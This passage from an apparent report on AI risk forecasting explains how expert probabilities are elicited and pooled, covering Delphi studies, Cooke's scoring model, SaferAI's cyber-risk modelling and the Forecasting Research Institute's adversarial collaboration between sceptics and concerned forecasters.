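A single very high answer dominates the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is more sensitive to a single very low answer, and is zero if any expert answers zero. The median does not depend on how extreme these answers are, which helps if the outlying expert misread the question but is a serious fault if that expert noticed something everyone else missed. The median can also jump. If four experts say 10% and six say 0.1%, it is 0.1%, but if two of the six switch to 10%, it becomes 10%.

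Under the arithmetic mean, one worried expert in ten is enough to stop the model (the pooled figure is 1.09%). Under either of the other rules, it takes five in ten. LEAP's headline figures are medians, so the 2% chance of catastrophe by 2050 would probably have been higher if the institute had reported means. A company that picks its rule after seeing the experts' answers can often pick its result too, so it matters that somebody fixes the rule beforehand.

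### What the rules can and cannot do

Statisticians have tried to choose a rule for combining judgements by listing the properties a good one should have. Two of these properties seem hard to give up, but no sensible rule has both.

One is that evidence should have the same effect whether it arrives before or after pooling. Suppose the panel of ten sees a test result that they all agree is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If each expert updates first, the two worried ones move from 10% to 53% and the other eight from 0.1% to about 1%, so the arithmetic mean is 11.3%. If the regulator takes the mean first, it is 2.08%, and updating raises it to 17.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives 2.5% in either order.

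The other property is that splitting an event into parts shouldn't change its probability. Say two experts both put the chance of an AI disaster at 10%. One gives 9% to a biological disaster and 1% to a cyberattack, and the other gives 1% and 9%. The arithmetic mean is 5% for each kind of disaster, or 10% in all. With more than two possible outcomes, the geometric rule takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome and scales the results so that they add up to 100%. That gives 3.1% for each kind of disaster and 6.25% in all, even though both experts said 10%. A regulator who used this rule could lower the measured risk by asking about each kind of disaster separately.

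In the 1980s statisticians proved that, with three or more possible outcomes, the only rule with both properties is to adopt a single expert's probabilities. So the choice between the means has to depend on the kind of disagreement. If the experts have incompatible theories, and each is equally likely to be right, the arithmetic mean is the correct probability. The geometric mean makes more sense when the experts share a theory and differ mainly because each has made some error in applying it. The dispute over AI catastrophe looks more like a clash of theories, which favours the arithmetic mean.

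Some forecasters then extremise the pooled figure, which means pushing it further from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. They reason that, as with the two testers who each had one positive result, experts who each hold only part of the evidence give cautious estimates, and their combined evidence justifies a bolder one. But with a power of 1.5, the panel's arithmetic mean falls from 2.08% to 0.31%, and the model that had failed now passes.

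For rare catastrophes, extremising may move the combined estimate in the wrong direction. The two testers should have moved from 50% to 90%, further from the 10% they started with, but extremising leaves 50% unchanged. Suppose two experts begin by thinking that some disaster has a one-in-a-million chance, and then each finds separate evidence that raises it to 0.1%. Each piece of evidence has multiplied the odds by about 1,000, so the two together justify a probability of about 50%. Extremising would instead move their shared 0.1% even closer to zero. The right adjustment depends on where the experts started and how much of their evidence is separate, and neither is known for AI risk.

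As part of structured elicitation, more elaborate methods weight experts by how well they have done on test questions. CCSP reports that comparisons have found that simple weighted averages usually do about as well as the sophisticated formulas.

### The case against pooling

Morgan and Keith prefer not to pool experts' judgements in most cases where the experts hold different views of how the world works. CCSP, citing a 1996 article by Keith, notes that choosing experts is unlike drawing a random sample. A poll of enough voters will get close to the true share of the vote, but a panel of scientists offers no such guarantee, since the one outlier may be correct and everyone else wrong. The proportion of experts who hold a theory therefore doesn't give the probability that it is true.

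The way people choose panels makes this worse. In the 2014 slides *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan recommends including someone from every major school of thought to learn the full range of responsible opinion. This is sensible, but the number of people on each side of such a panel depends mostly on whom the organisers invited. In the panel of ten, replacing two optimists with two pessimists would raise the arithmetic mean from 2.08% to 4.06% without any new evidence about AI.

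Morgan adds that when experts rely on very different models of the science, a combined distribution "may not adequately represent anyone's judgment". Eight of the ten panel members think the 2.08% figure is about twenty times too high, and two think it is about five times too low. None of them could defend it by describing how the catastrophe would come about. Pooling can also hide who disagrees with whom. CCSP mentions a 1994 survey of experts on the damage climate change would do, in which natural scientists and social scientists gave systematically different answers, a pattern that an average would not have shown.

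Analysts should not combine experts' distributions before feeding them into a non-linear model. The formula for expected harm is non-linear because it multiplies its inputs. For example, one expert might predict 1,000 attacks a year with a 10% success rate, which makes 100 successful attacks, while another predicts 100 attacks with a 0.1% success rate, which makes 0.1. The average of their conclusions is about 50 successful attacks a year. An analyst who averages the inputs first gets 550 attacks with a 5.05% success rate, or about 28 successful attacks. This result is lower because averaging each input separately ignores the fact that the expert who predicts more attacks also predicts a higher success rate.

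Morgan and Keith recommend running the whole analysis once for each expert and showing the decision-maker how the decision changes, if it does. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and a safeguard costing $20 million would halve its probability. For an expert who puts the probability at 10%, the safeguard prevents $5 billion of expected harm. For one who puts it at 0.1%, it prevents $50 million. Both should want the safeguard, despite their hundredfold disagreement. But if the option were a delay that cost $1 billion and removed the risk entirely, it would prevent $10 billion of expected harm by the first estimate and only $100 million by the second, so the experts should disagree about whether to delay. Their disagreement about the probability is worth the regulator's time only in the second case, and a pooled probability would not show this.

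Morgan's slides also warn that people can know a great deal about a topic and still be unable to predict it. Morgan thinks this is more likely the more the outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave, as an AI catastrophe would. If none of the ten experts can predict such outcomes, no rule for combining their judgements will produce a reliable prediction.

### Weighting the experts without saying so

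Keeping the experts' answers separate works well for informing a decision, but the regulator eventually has to decide whether to release the model. Defenders of pooling have a good reply here, that any decision will favour some experts over others and it is better to do this openly.

For the panel of ten, the regulator's decision implies a range for w, the weight on the worried view. Under the arithmetic mean, the pooled risk is w × 10% + (1 − w) × 0.1%, which is below the 1% threshold only if w is less than 1/11, or about 9%. A regulator who releases the model while claiming to respect the threshold is therefore treating the worried view as less than about 9% likely to be right, though a fifth of the panel holds it. A regulator who blocks the model is giving that view at least that much weight. Refusing to release anything that any expert considers too dangerous is also a form of weighting.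 It puts all the weight on the most worried expert, so the main decision becomes whom to let onto the panel.

The reply is slightly weaker than its defenders think, because the implied weight depends on the pooling rule they assume. With the geometric mean of odds, the regulator could give the worried view a weight of up to 49% and still release the model. A regulator may also be following a procedure, such as requiring most of the panel to approve, without holding any opinion about who is right. The calculation does give people a question they can argue about, which is whether the two worried experts have at least one chance in eleven of being right. Their colleagues can discuss this by looking at the pair's reasons and records and at what the other eight may have missed, whereas it is hard to say anything useful about whether the risk is 2.08% or 0.26%.

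## What can structured expert elicitation deliver?

A pooling rule combines experts' numbers as given, so it can't correct the number of an expert who misread the question or forgot an obvious objection. Structured expert elicitation is meant to improve the numbers before they are pooled. It is a fixed procedure for asking experts for numerical judgements and their reasons, and for recording or combining the answers. The procedures that matter most for AI are the Delphi method, the IDEA protocol and Cooke's classical model.

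### Delphi and IDEA

In the Delphi method, an organiser sends every expert the same questions, and the experts answer separately and explain their reasoning. The organiser then sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names, and invites them to revise. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. Because the experts don't know who said what, a junior researcher has less reason to defer to a famous one, who can also change position without embarrassment.

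Exchanging reasons helps most when experts have understood a question differently. One expert on cybercrime might count every phishing email as an attack, while another counts a campaign of a thousand emails as a single attack. Their figures would differ by a factor of a thousand even if they agreed about what criminals do, but they would soon discover the mismatch by reading each other's reasons. Exchanging reasons helps much less when experts hold incompatible theories. Their answers may still converge, because people whose answers are far from the median often move towards it, but the organiser learns nothing new about AI from that.

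IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modified form of Delphi in which the experts talk to one another. They first research the question and answer it privately. They then discuss their answers, usually with a facilitator, and each gives a second private estimate. The organiser combines only the second estimates. The discussion is meant to help the experts share evidence and settle what the question means, and they don't have to agree on an answer.

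For each quantity, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Letting experts choose their own confidence level should make them less overconfident, but the organiser then has to convert their ranges to the same level. A simple way is to widen each side of the range in proportion to the confidence level. If an expert's best guess is 30 successful attacks, with 60% confidence in a range of 20 to 60, then the 90% range should be one and a half times as wide on each side of the best guess, or 15 to 75.

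### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a risk analyst, developed the classical model to measure how good each expert is at estimating, which Delphi and IDEA don't do. Besides the questions that matter, the organiser asks around ten others from the same field, whose answers the organiser knows but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall in them about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

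The calibration score measures how well an expert's record fits that pattern. Let pᵢ be the expected share of true answers in interval i, and sᵢ the actual share. The mismatch is

D = s₁ ln(s₁ ÷ p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂ ÷ p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃ ÷ p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄ ÷ p₄)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. With N questions, this is roughly the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2 × N × D.

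Calibration alone would be too kind to an expert whose ranges are so wide as to be useless, so Cooke adds an information score. If rᵢ is the share of the whole range of plausible answers that interval i takes up, then the score for one question is

information = p₁ ln(p₁ ÷ r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂ ÷ r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃ ÷ r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄ ÷ r₄)

The organiser averages this over the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by information. Here are two invented experts who each answer ten questions on a scale from 0 to 100, giving similar values every time:

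| | Cautious expert | Bold expert |
|---|---|---|
| Typical three values | 10, 40, 80 | 45, 50, 55 |
| True answers in each interval | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.13 | 1.76 |
| Weight | 97% | 3% |

The bold expert is about 13 times as informative, but their ranges contain only four of the ten true answers when they should have contained nine. The penalty for those misses is far larger than the reward for precision. The organiser then uses the weights to average the experts' answers to the questions that matter, often after dropping anyone whose calibration score is very low.

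This method nearly always beats equal weighting on the questions used to set the weights, but that is weak evidence because the weights already favour the experts who did well on those questions. A fairer test is to set the weights using some of the known-answer questions and score the result on the rest. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen did this for 14 studies, leaving out one question at a time, and Cooke's performance weights beat equal weights in nine. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable to Cooke's would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. Cooke objected that the test was unfair to performance weighting, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong gives that expert more weight when the same question is scored.

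In a larger comparison published in 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of the questions in each of 33 studies and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the studies, which is very unlikely to be luck. But they measured success by multiplying calibration by information, and the performance-weighted answers scored higher overall because they were about twice as informative, despite being somewhat less well calibrated. That may suit an engineer who needs a usable estimate, but it is worse for a regulator worried about rare disasters, who would usually prefer a range that is too wide to one that misses the truth.

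### What 272 experts said about 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. The first round, in September 2025, collected ratings and reasons. In the next two rounds, in October and November, the experts saw how the others had answered and why, and could revise their own ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 took part in all three rounds.

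For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. "Substantial" harm meant, for example, 1 to 99 casualties or losses of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" harm went up to a million deaths or $10 billion, and "catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion. The experts did this once for a world where companies and governments carry on as they are, and once for a world where they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These were the average probabilities of catastrophe for the five risks that the experts rated most severe:

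| Risk | Carrying on as now (95% interval) | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not the range of expert opinion. If half the panel had said 0% and the other half 43%, the average would still be 21.5%, and the interval around it would be narrow if the panel were large enough.

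The word "catastrophic" also covers different outcomes. The scale had ten kinds of harm, so one expert could choose the top level while imagining a $100 billion loss and another while imagining the global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be equally bad, and that lasting authoritarian rule might belong in the same category as more than 100 million deaths. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is therefore not the probability that they will kill a million people. After a pilot, the researchers also raised the financial bar for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss now fits no level.

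The results also depend on who answered. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of ratings per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10% even with practical efforts, received 34. People who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it. Some participants had also nominated themselves, and the researchers warn that such people may be more concerned than experts in general.

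The main article gives the final ratings without showing how much they had changed since September, so readers can't tell whether the experts persuaded one another. In the later rounds, the experts saw their earlier answers already filled in, so it was easiest to leave them alone. This saved time, but it makes stable answers weaker evidence that the experts had reconsidered them and decided not to change them.

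Saeri and colleagues counted the panel's rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% matched the median exactly. The panel met this standard 81% of the time when the median expert called a group extremely vulnerable to a risk, compared with 14% when the median was "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues set no such standard for the probabilities of harm, where experts differed most over how much weight to put on catastrophe. They conclude that the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" these disagreements, especially for risks with no historical record, and suggest that adversarial collaboration might do better. Some other disputes were about values. For example, another round of questions is unlikely to settle whether companies that supply computing power should answer for what others do with it,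 because that depends on how one thinks about blame.

### From a test score to a dollar figure

A government that accepted the 21% would still not know which models to restrict, because the figure isn't tied to anything a particular model can do. SaferAI, a non-profit group that works on AI risk management, tries to make that link. In December 2025, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

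1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate all of these for a world without useful AI, from crime data, past cases and expert review.
4. Choose tests of AI models that bear on each quantity.
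5. Ask experts how the quantities would change if attackers had a model with a given test score.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into a yearly loss.

To check the third step, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for those three. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that expert review can catch gross errors, though the test involved only one expert and one scenario.

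The results depend mostly on the fifth step. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, using two sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 tasks built from real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The researchers ordered each set by difficulty and picked five tasks from it. For each task, they asked experts to suppose it was the hardest a model could reliably solve, meaning more than nine times in ten. The experts then estimated how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to get through a given stage of the attack. They were supposed to consider what else such a model could probably do, because solving puzzles does not itself make criminals money. Their answers give five points on a line from test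 score to risk, and the researchers fill in the rest.

In the last step, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from curves fitted to that expert's answers, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results represents the panel's uncertainty about the total. Using a single expert in each run avoids the mistake of pooling the experts' inputs before multiplying them. The output can support a statement such as "if a model scores above this level, we are 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year", which a regulator could compare directly with a risk threshold.

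The simulation's results reflect only the uncertainty included in its inputs. Experts gave ranges for averages, such as the average damage from a successful attack, and people find it hard to allow for a rare attack thousands of times worse than the rest. Murray and colleagues say this probably underestimates the total when damage varies greatly between attacks, and they recommend modelling extreme cases separately. The model also leaves out some connections between its parts. For example, criminals would presumably make more attempts if attacks succeeded more often, but in the model the number of attackers doesn't depend on the success rate.

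### Where the panel came apart

Only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, had a full human panel. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, give a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates, and then revise them after an online discussion led by superforecasters. A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work.

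The nine experts differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than over the chance that a stage would succeed. They also disagreed more about quantities as the hypothetical model became more capable. Murray and colleagues point out in the cyber study that part of this may be because a probability can't go above 100%, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. The disagreement still matters for the final estimate, because the quantities are multiplied by all the other factors.

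Some answers were inconsistent. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the starting value. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability on one quantity, as if solving the hardest task made no more difference than solving the easiest. Both look like mistakes by tired people filling in a long form, though either could be a considered opinion.

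The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as they might if they took the others' disagreement as a reason for doubt. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. A low correlation isn't necessarily a fault, because an expert with good evidence that the others lack should be confident even when far from the average. Treating it as a fault assumes something close to the equal weight view.

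### Language models in place of experts

Finding nine experts for every scenario would be slow and expensive, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different cybersecurity specialists. They compared its estimates with the humans' on the ransomware scenario. Its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. If it were 70% too low on the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack, the total would be 97% too low. The humans' estimates of how much AI multiplies the total risk were sometimes more than ten times higher than the model's.

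The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. This may not mean they were more accurate, because five personas of the same language model have all learned from the same data and probably make highly correlated errors. Their estimates changed little in a second round. They sometimes predicted that a more capable AI would help criminals less, which makes no sense when it can do everything the less capable one can.

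In two scenarios, espionage by a state and ransomware against large firms, the estimates implied that the best AI of late 2025 would reduce the expected damage. The language model's explanation was that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers. The reduction also had a statistical cause, because the starting estimates allowed for a small chance of very high values and the language model often replaced them with a narrower, more even range. Cutting off the high values lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same.

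Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures from the cyber study for decisions. They see more value in the comparisons, such as which stages of an attack benefit most from AI, and in giving critics specific numbers to dispute. The numbers also go out of date quickly, because the method needs tests that the best models can't yet pass. The leading model solved a little over half of Cybench in late 2025, and by July 2026 the best score was about 93%.

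### One threshold for every company?

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) used the same approach in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* to look for minimum thresholds that all the leading companies could share. Their headline estimate is that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime if it were open to the public. They compare this with $1 billion, the property damage figure in California's law. To keep the added damage below that figure, a company would have to restrict access enough to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

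The researchers acknowledge that these numbers are rough. They guessed the inputs themselves instead of getting them from a panel of experts, and they did not run a simulation to carry the uncertainty through to the results. All the numbers scale with an estimate of $500 billion for current cybercrime damage, which has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researchers adjusted the figures for ten types of attack to add up to that total, so those figures aren't independent evidence.

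The estimate also assumes that AI does not help defenders. About $49.7 billion of the added damage comes from common crimes such as phishing, where the researchers think defensive AI is most advanced. If defensive AI prevented half of that damage, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. If it prevented all of it, $18.3 billion would remain, or about $3.7 billion even with the lowest figure for current cybercrime.

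The conclusion that public access exceeds $1 billion holds even with considerable doubt about the inputs, but partly because $1 billion is a low threshold. It is 0.2% of $500 billion, and any tool that made criminals slightly more productive would exceed it. Anterola and colleagues also note that California's figure applies to a single incident, while theirs adds up a year of mostly small crimes. A model could therefore exceed their limit without ever causing a catastrophe as defined in the law.

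They base their proposed threshold on a test result that an outside auditor can check, rather than on the dollar estimate of harm. Its lowest level is reached when a model shows the first reliable sign that it can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network from start to finish, with a fixed budget of computation. No model had done this before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. They use the harm estimate to explain why this ability matters.

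For biological weapons, they conclude that nobody can yet set a numerical threshold of this kind. Cybercrime has records of attacks, successes and losses, so experts will eventually have data to correct a bad estimate. For sophisticated biological attacks, there have been almost no attempts, nobody has observed the full sequence succeed, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts can estimate each stage, from choosing a pathogen to releasing it, but they have no outcomes to check their estimates against.

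Tests of AI models don't fill the gap. Models already do very well on questions about planning an attack, and on one test of practical virology they score about 52%, compared with about 22% for human experts. The harder stages may be obtaining materials, stabilising the agent and delivering it, and no widely accepted test covers them. Anthropic's trials of how much its models improve people's written laboratory plans come closest to covering the whole process. They found a 1.82-fold improvement with one model and 1.97-fold with a later one, and the company then judged the next model slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the company published no confidence intervals, so the differences between models could be noise. Anterola and colleagues can describe what a threshold would look like, such as a doubling of the chance of success that comes mainly from the physical stages, but the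 expert estimates it would need do not exist.

### Many small questions or one large one

SaferAI's method is based on the idea that experts do better with narrow questions. A malware specialist can say something useful about whether a program will get past antivirus software, but much less about total ransomware losses. Narrow questions also match what model tests measure and help locate disagreements. If two experts' estimates of total losses differ tenfold, their answers to narrower questions might show that the whole difference comes from the number of attackers.

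Murray and colleagues also give reasons not to split a question too far. An expert asked whether a foreign intelligence service could break into a network can draw on a general sense of how often such services succeed, including by methods nobody has thought to list. A model that lists the methods will leave some out. If a terrorist group could obtain a pathogen in any of three independent ways, each with a 10% chance of success, its overall chance would be 27%, but a model that included only one of them would give 10%. Experts may also have different attacks in mind when they answer, in which case the product of their answers doesn't describe any attack that could happen. As a compromise, the researchers suggest that splitting should stop when choosing the parts would introduce more error than a single broad judgement.

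When an expert splits a question into smaller ones, the errors can compound or partly cancel. Suppose an attack has five stages and the expert is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 on each. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel, and the combined estimate will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.5. If the expert overrates criminals at every stage, it will be wrong by a factor of 7.6. Splitting a question therefore protects against careless mistakes much better than against a mistaken view of the world, and the deepest disputes about AI are over views of the world.

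Broad categories have a similar problem when nobody asks about the total. The 272 experts put each of the 24 risks at 5% or more, even with practical efforts to reduce them. If those catastrophes were independent, the chance of at least one happening within five years would be over 70%. If they would all happen together or not at all, it could be as low as 12%. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to combine the figures, since they never asked for the joint probability and the risks are probably correlated. An organiser can avoid this problem by asking for the total as well as the parts. If the two don't match, the organiser can ask whether the expert left something out of the parts or didn't think hard enough about the total.

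### Known answers for events that have never happened

Cooke's model could in principle show whose estimates of AI risk deserve more weight, but only with suitable test questions. A volcanologist estimating the chance of an eruption can answer questions about measurements from earlier eruptions, which draw on the same knowledge. The nearest equivalents in AI are questions about models' test scores next year, reported cybercrime losses, and the results of trials in which people attempt a task with and without a model. Skill at predicting these may have little to do with skill at predicting whether a government would contain an engineered pandemic.

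Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions of such trials before the results are known, which would at least test part of their method. They also suggest checking their forecasts against the records of security firms. If they forecast that a model will cause a large rise in ransomware attacks, the rise should appear in those records. But new models come out every few months while criminals and defences keep changing, so it will be hard to say which model caused a rise, or whether it would have happened anyway.

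Experts' probabilities for rare events are also hard to check. Suppose an expert gives a 0.1% chance to each of a series of unrelated disasters. An organiser would need about 300 such questions, with no disasters, to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Studies that use Cooke's model usually have around ten questions. That can be enough to show that an expert's ranges are too narrow, but not for a regulator to decide whether to believe an expert who says 1% or one who says 0.1%.

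Breaking a risk into stages makes some of it testable. An organiser can check cybersecurity experts' estimates of how often phishing works, and virologists' estimates of how often novices complete a laboratory procedure. Estimates of how many people would launch an attack if AI made it easier are much harder to check, because criminals don't disclose their numbers and there are too few would-be bioterrorists to provide useful statistics. In SaferAI's panel, the number of attackers was among the quantities the experts disagreed about most.

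## Do opponents who work together come to agree?

Saeri and colleagues ended their Delphi study by suggesting that adversarial collaboration might do more to resolve disputes about risks with no historical record. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree jointly design questions or tests to distinguish between their views. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed it as an alternative to the usual quarrel in academic journals, where one researcher publishes a critique, the other publishes a reply, and neither concedes much.

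Under guidelines that Kahneman published with Barbara Mellers and Ralph Hertwig in 2001, the opponents first agree on an experiment. Each then writes down what they expect to happen, what result would change their mind, and how they would interpret a result they didn't want. A neutral arbiter helps settle arguments over the design and controls the data, and everyone agrees beforehand to publish one joint article. The predictions have to come before the results because clever people can explain away almost any result they have already seen.

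Opponents who work together sometimes resolve much of their disagreement. The psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had reached opposite conclusions about whether people perform better when they help set their own goals. With a colleague as go-between, they ran joint experiments and in 1988 traced most of the conflict to differences in their instructions. Latham had given people reasons for the goals, while Erez had only told them what the goals were. But Kahneman's own collaboration with Hertwig, on errors in judging probability, ended with them interpreting the same results differently.

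### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's estimates of 20% and 0.12% for an AI catastrophe come from an adversarial collaboration it ran in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to a forecasting tournament. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the full account, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

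The institute recruited 11 sceptics who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. It also recruited 11 concerned participants whom it expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. They were a mixture of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the institute found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder that paid for the project. "Catastrophe" meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

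For eight weeks, the participants argued on an online forum and had a video call with an opponent every two weeks. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and asked each person to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
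|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

The groups' median estimates started 250 times apart and finished about 170 times apart, but the sceptics were responsible for little of that narrowing. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. The sceptics' median rose, but their mean fell.

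### Four explanations for the gap

At the end of the project, a survey asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists matched well. Concerned participants could explain that extinction requires many things to go wrong and that killing everyone is hard. Sceptics could explain that nobody knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, and that companies have reasons to rush. This is evidence that the two sides did not misunderstand each other, as critics of the earlier tournament had suspected they did. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence moderate in one place and strong in another. Moderate seems right, since people can list an argument with fairly little understanding of it, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

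Different expectations for the next few years don't seem to explain most of the disagreement, because the two groups mostly didn't come much closer when asked to assume the same events by 2030. For example, the median concerned participant thought it 80% likely that the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment, while the median sceptic thought it 10% likely. Neither would have changed their estimate of catastrophe on learning that the government had introduced this requirement.

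They came closer over a longer period and a wider range of harms. The researchers asked about AI causing extinction, a halving of the population or a severe drop in human well-being at any time in the next thousand years. These are the median answers, which need not add up:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
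| Any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the concerned group gave this an 88% chance and the sceptics 90%). But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median forecast was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics thought some tasks would remain hard for AI, and that slow progress in robotics and slow adoption would also hold it back. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop such powerful AI this century but not deploy it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

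Some of this agreement comes from combining different outcomes in one question. The sceptics were, if anything, more worried than the other group about people misusing AI in ways that badly damage well-being this century (4%, against 2%). But their median probability that an AI system would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was still 0.02%, against 12% for the other group. The closer figures may also partly reflect how little anyone knows about the distant future, since nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over a thousand years.

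The remaining explanation is that the participants reason differently about much more than AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Each side also tended to treat its own expected outcome as the default. In an invented example, a sceptic thinks catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, each with a one-in-four chance, which makes the risk about 0.1%. A concerned participant thinks survival requires three things to go right, each with a 90% chance, which makes the risk 27%. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, and they may not yet have disagreed about any single event.

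The evidence for this explanation is mostly the researchers' own reading of the discussions, but the explanation fits the dispute over design and emergence that Koçak and colleagues found in podcast interviews.

### How much is a crux worth?

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on the larger dispute. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. They turned 33 into questions for ten-minute forecasts and prepared four more detailed questions for forecasts of about an hour. All but one of the questions had a deadline around 2030.

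For each question, participants gave the probability of the event and their estimate of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then calculated the estimate if it didn't happen. In an example that Rosenberg and colleagues give, someone who puts catastrophe at 25% considers an event that is 20% likely and would lower the estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, the estimate must be

(25% − 20% × 6.2%) ÷ 80% = 29.7%

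The two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 25%. A consistent forecaster can expect to change their estimate, but can't expect it to rise or fall on average, because they should then have changed it already.

"Value of information" usually refers to how much an answer would improve a decision. Rosenberg and colleagues use it for how much an answer would change a belief:

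value of information = P(event) × D(estimate if it happens, current estimate) + P(no event) × D(estimate if it doesn't, current estimate)

D(q, p) = q ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

D is the improvement in accuracy that someone expects from moving from p to q, under a scoring rule that rewards assigning high probabilities to things that happen. In the example, D is 0.123 if the event happens and 0.0057 if it doesn't, so the value of information is 0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.0057, or about 0.029. A crystal ball that showed whether the catastrophe would occur would have a value of 0.562. The question is about 5% as informative as the crystal ball, which is roughly what the median concerned participant got from their own best question.

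For the median sceptic, the best question was worth nearly 10% as much as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, but sceptics have less left to learn. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, give more than a one-in-ten chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. Many questions were worth nothing. The Forecasting Research Institute's public data package, *adversarial-collab*, gives the example of a sceptic called Eve, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% and wouldn't change that if AI came to dominate the most expensive cyberattacks and a security breach killed or injured a hundred people.

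The value of discrimination applies the same idea to a pair of opponents:

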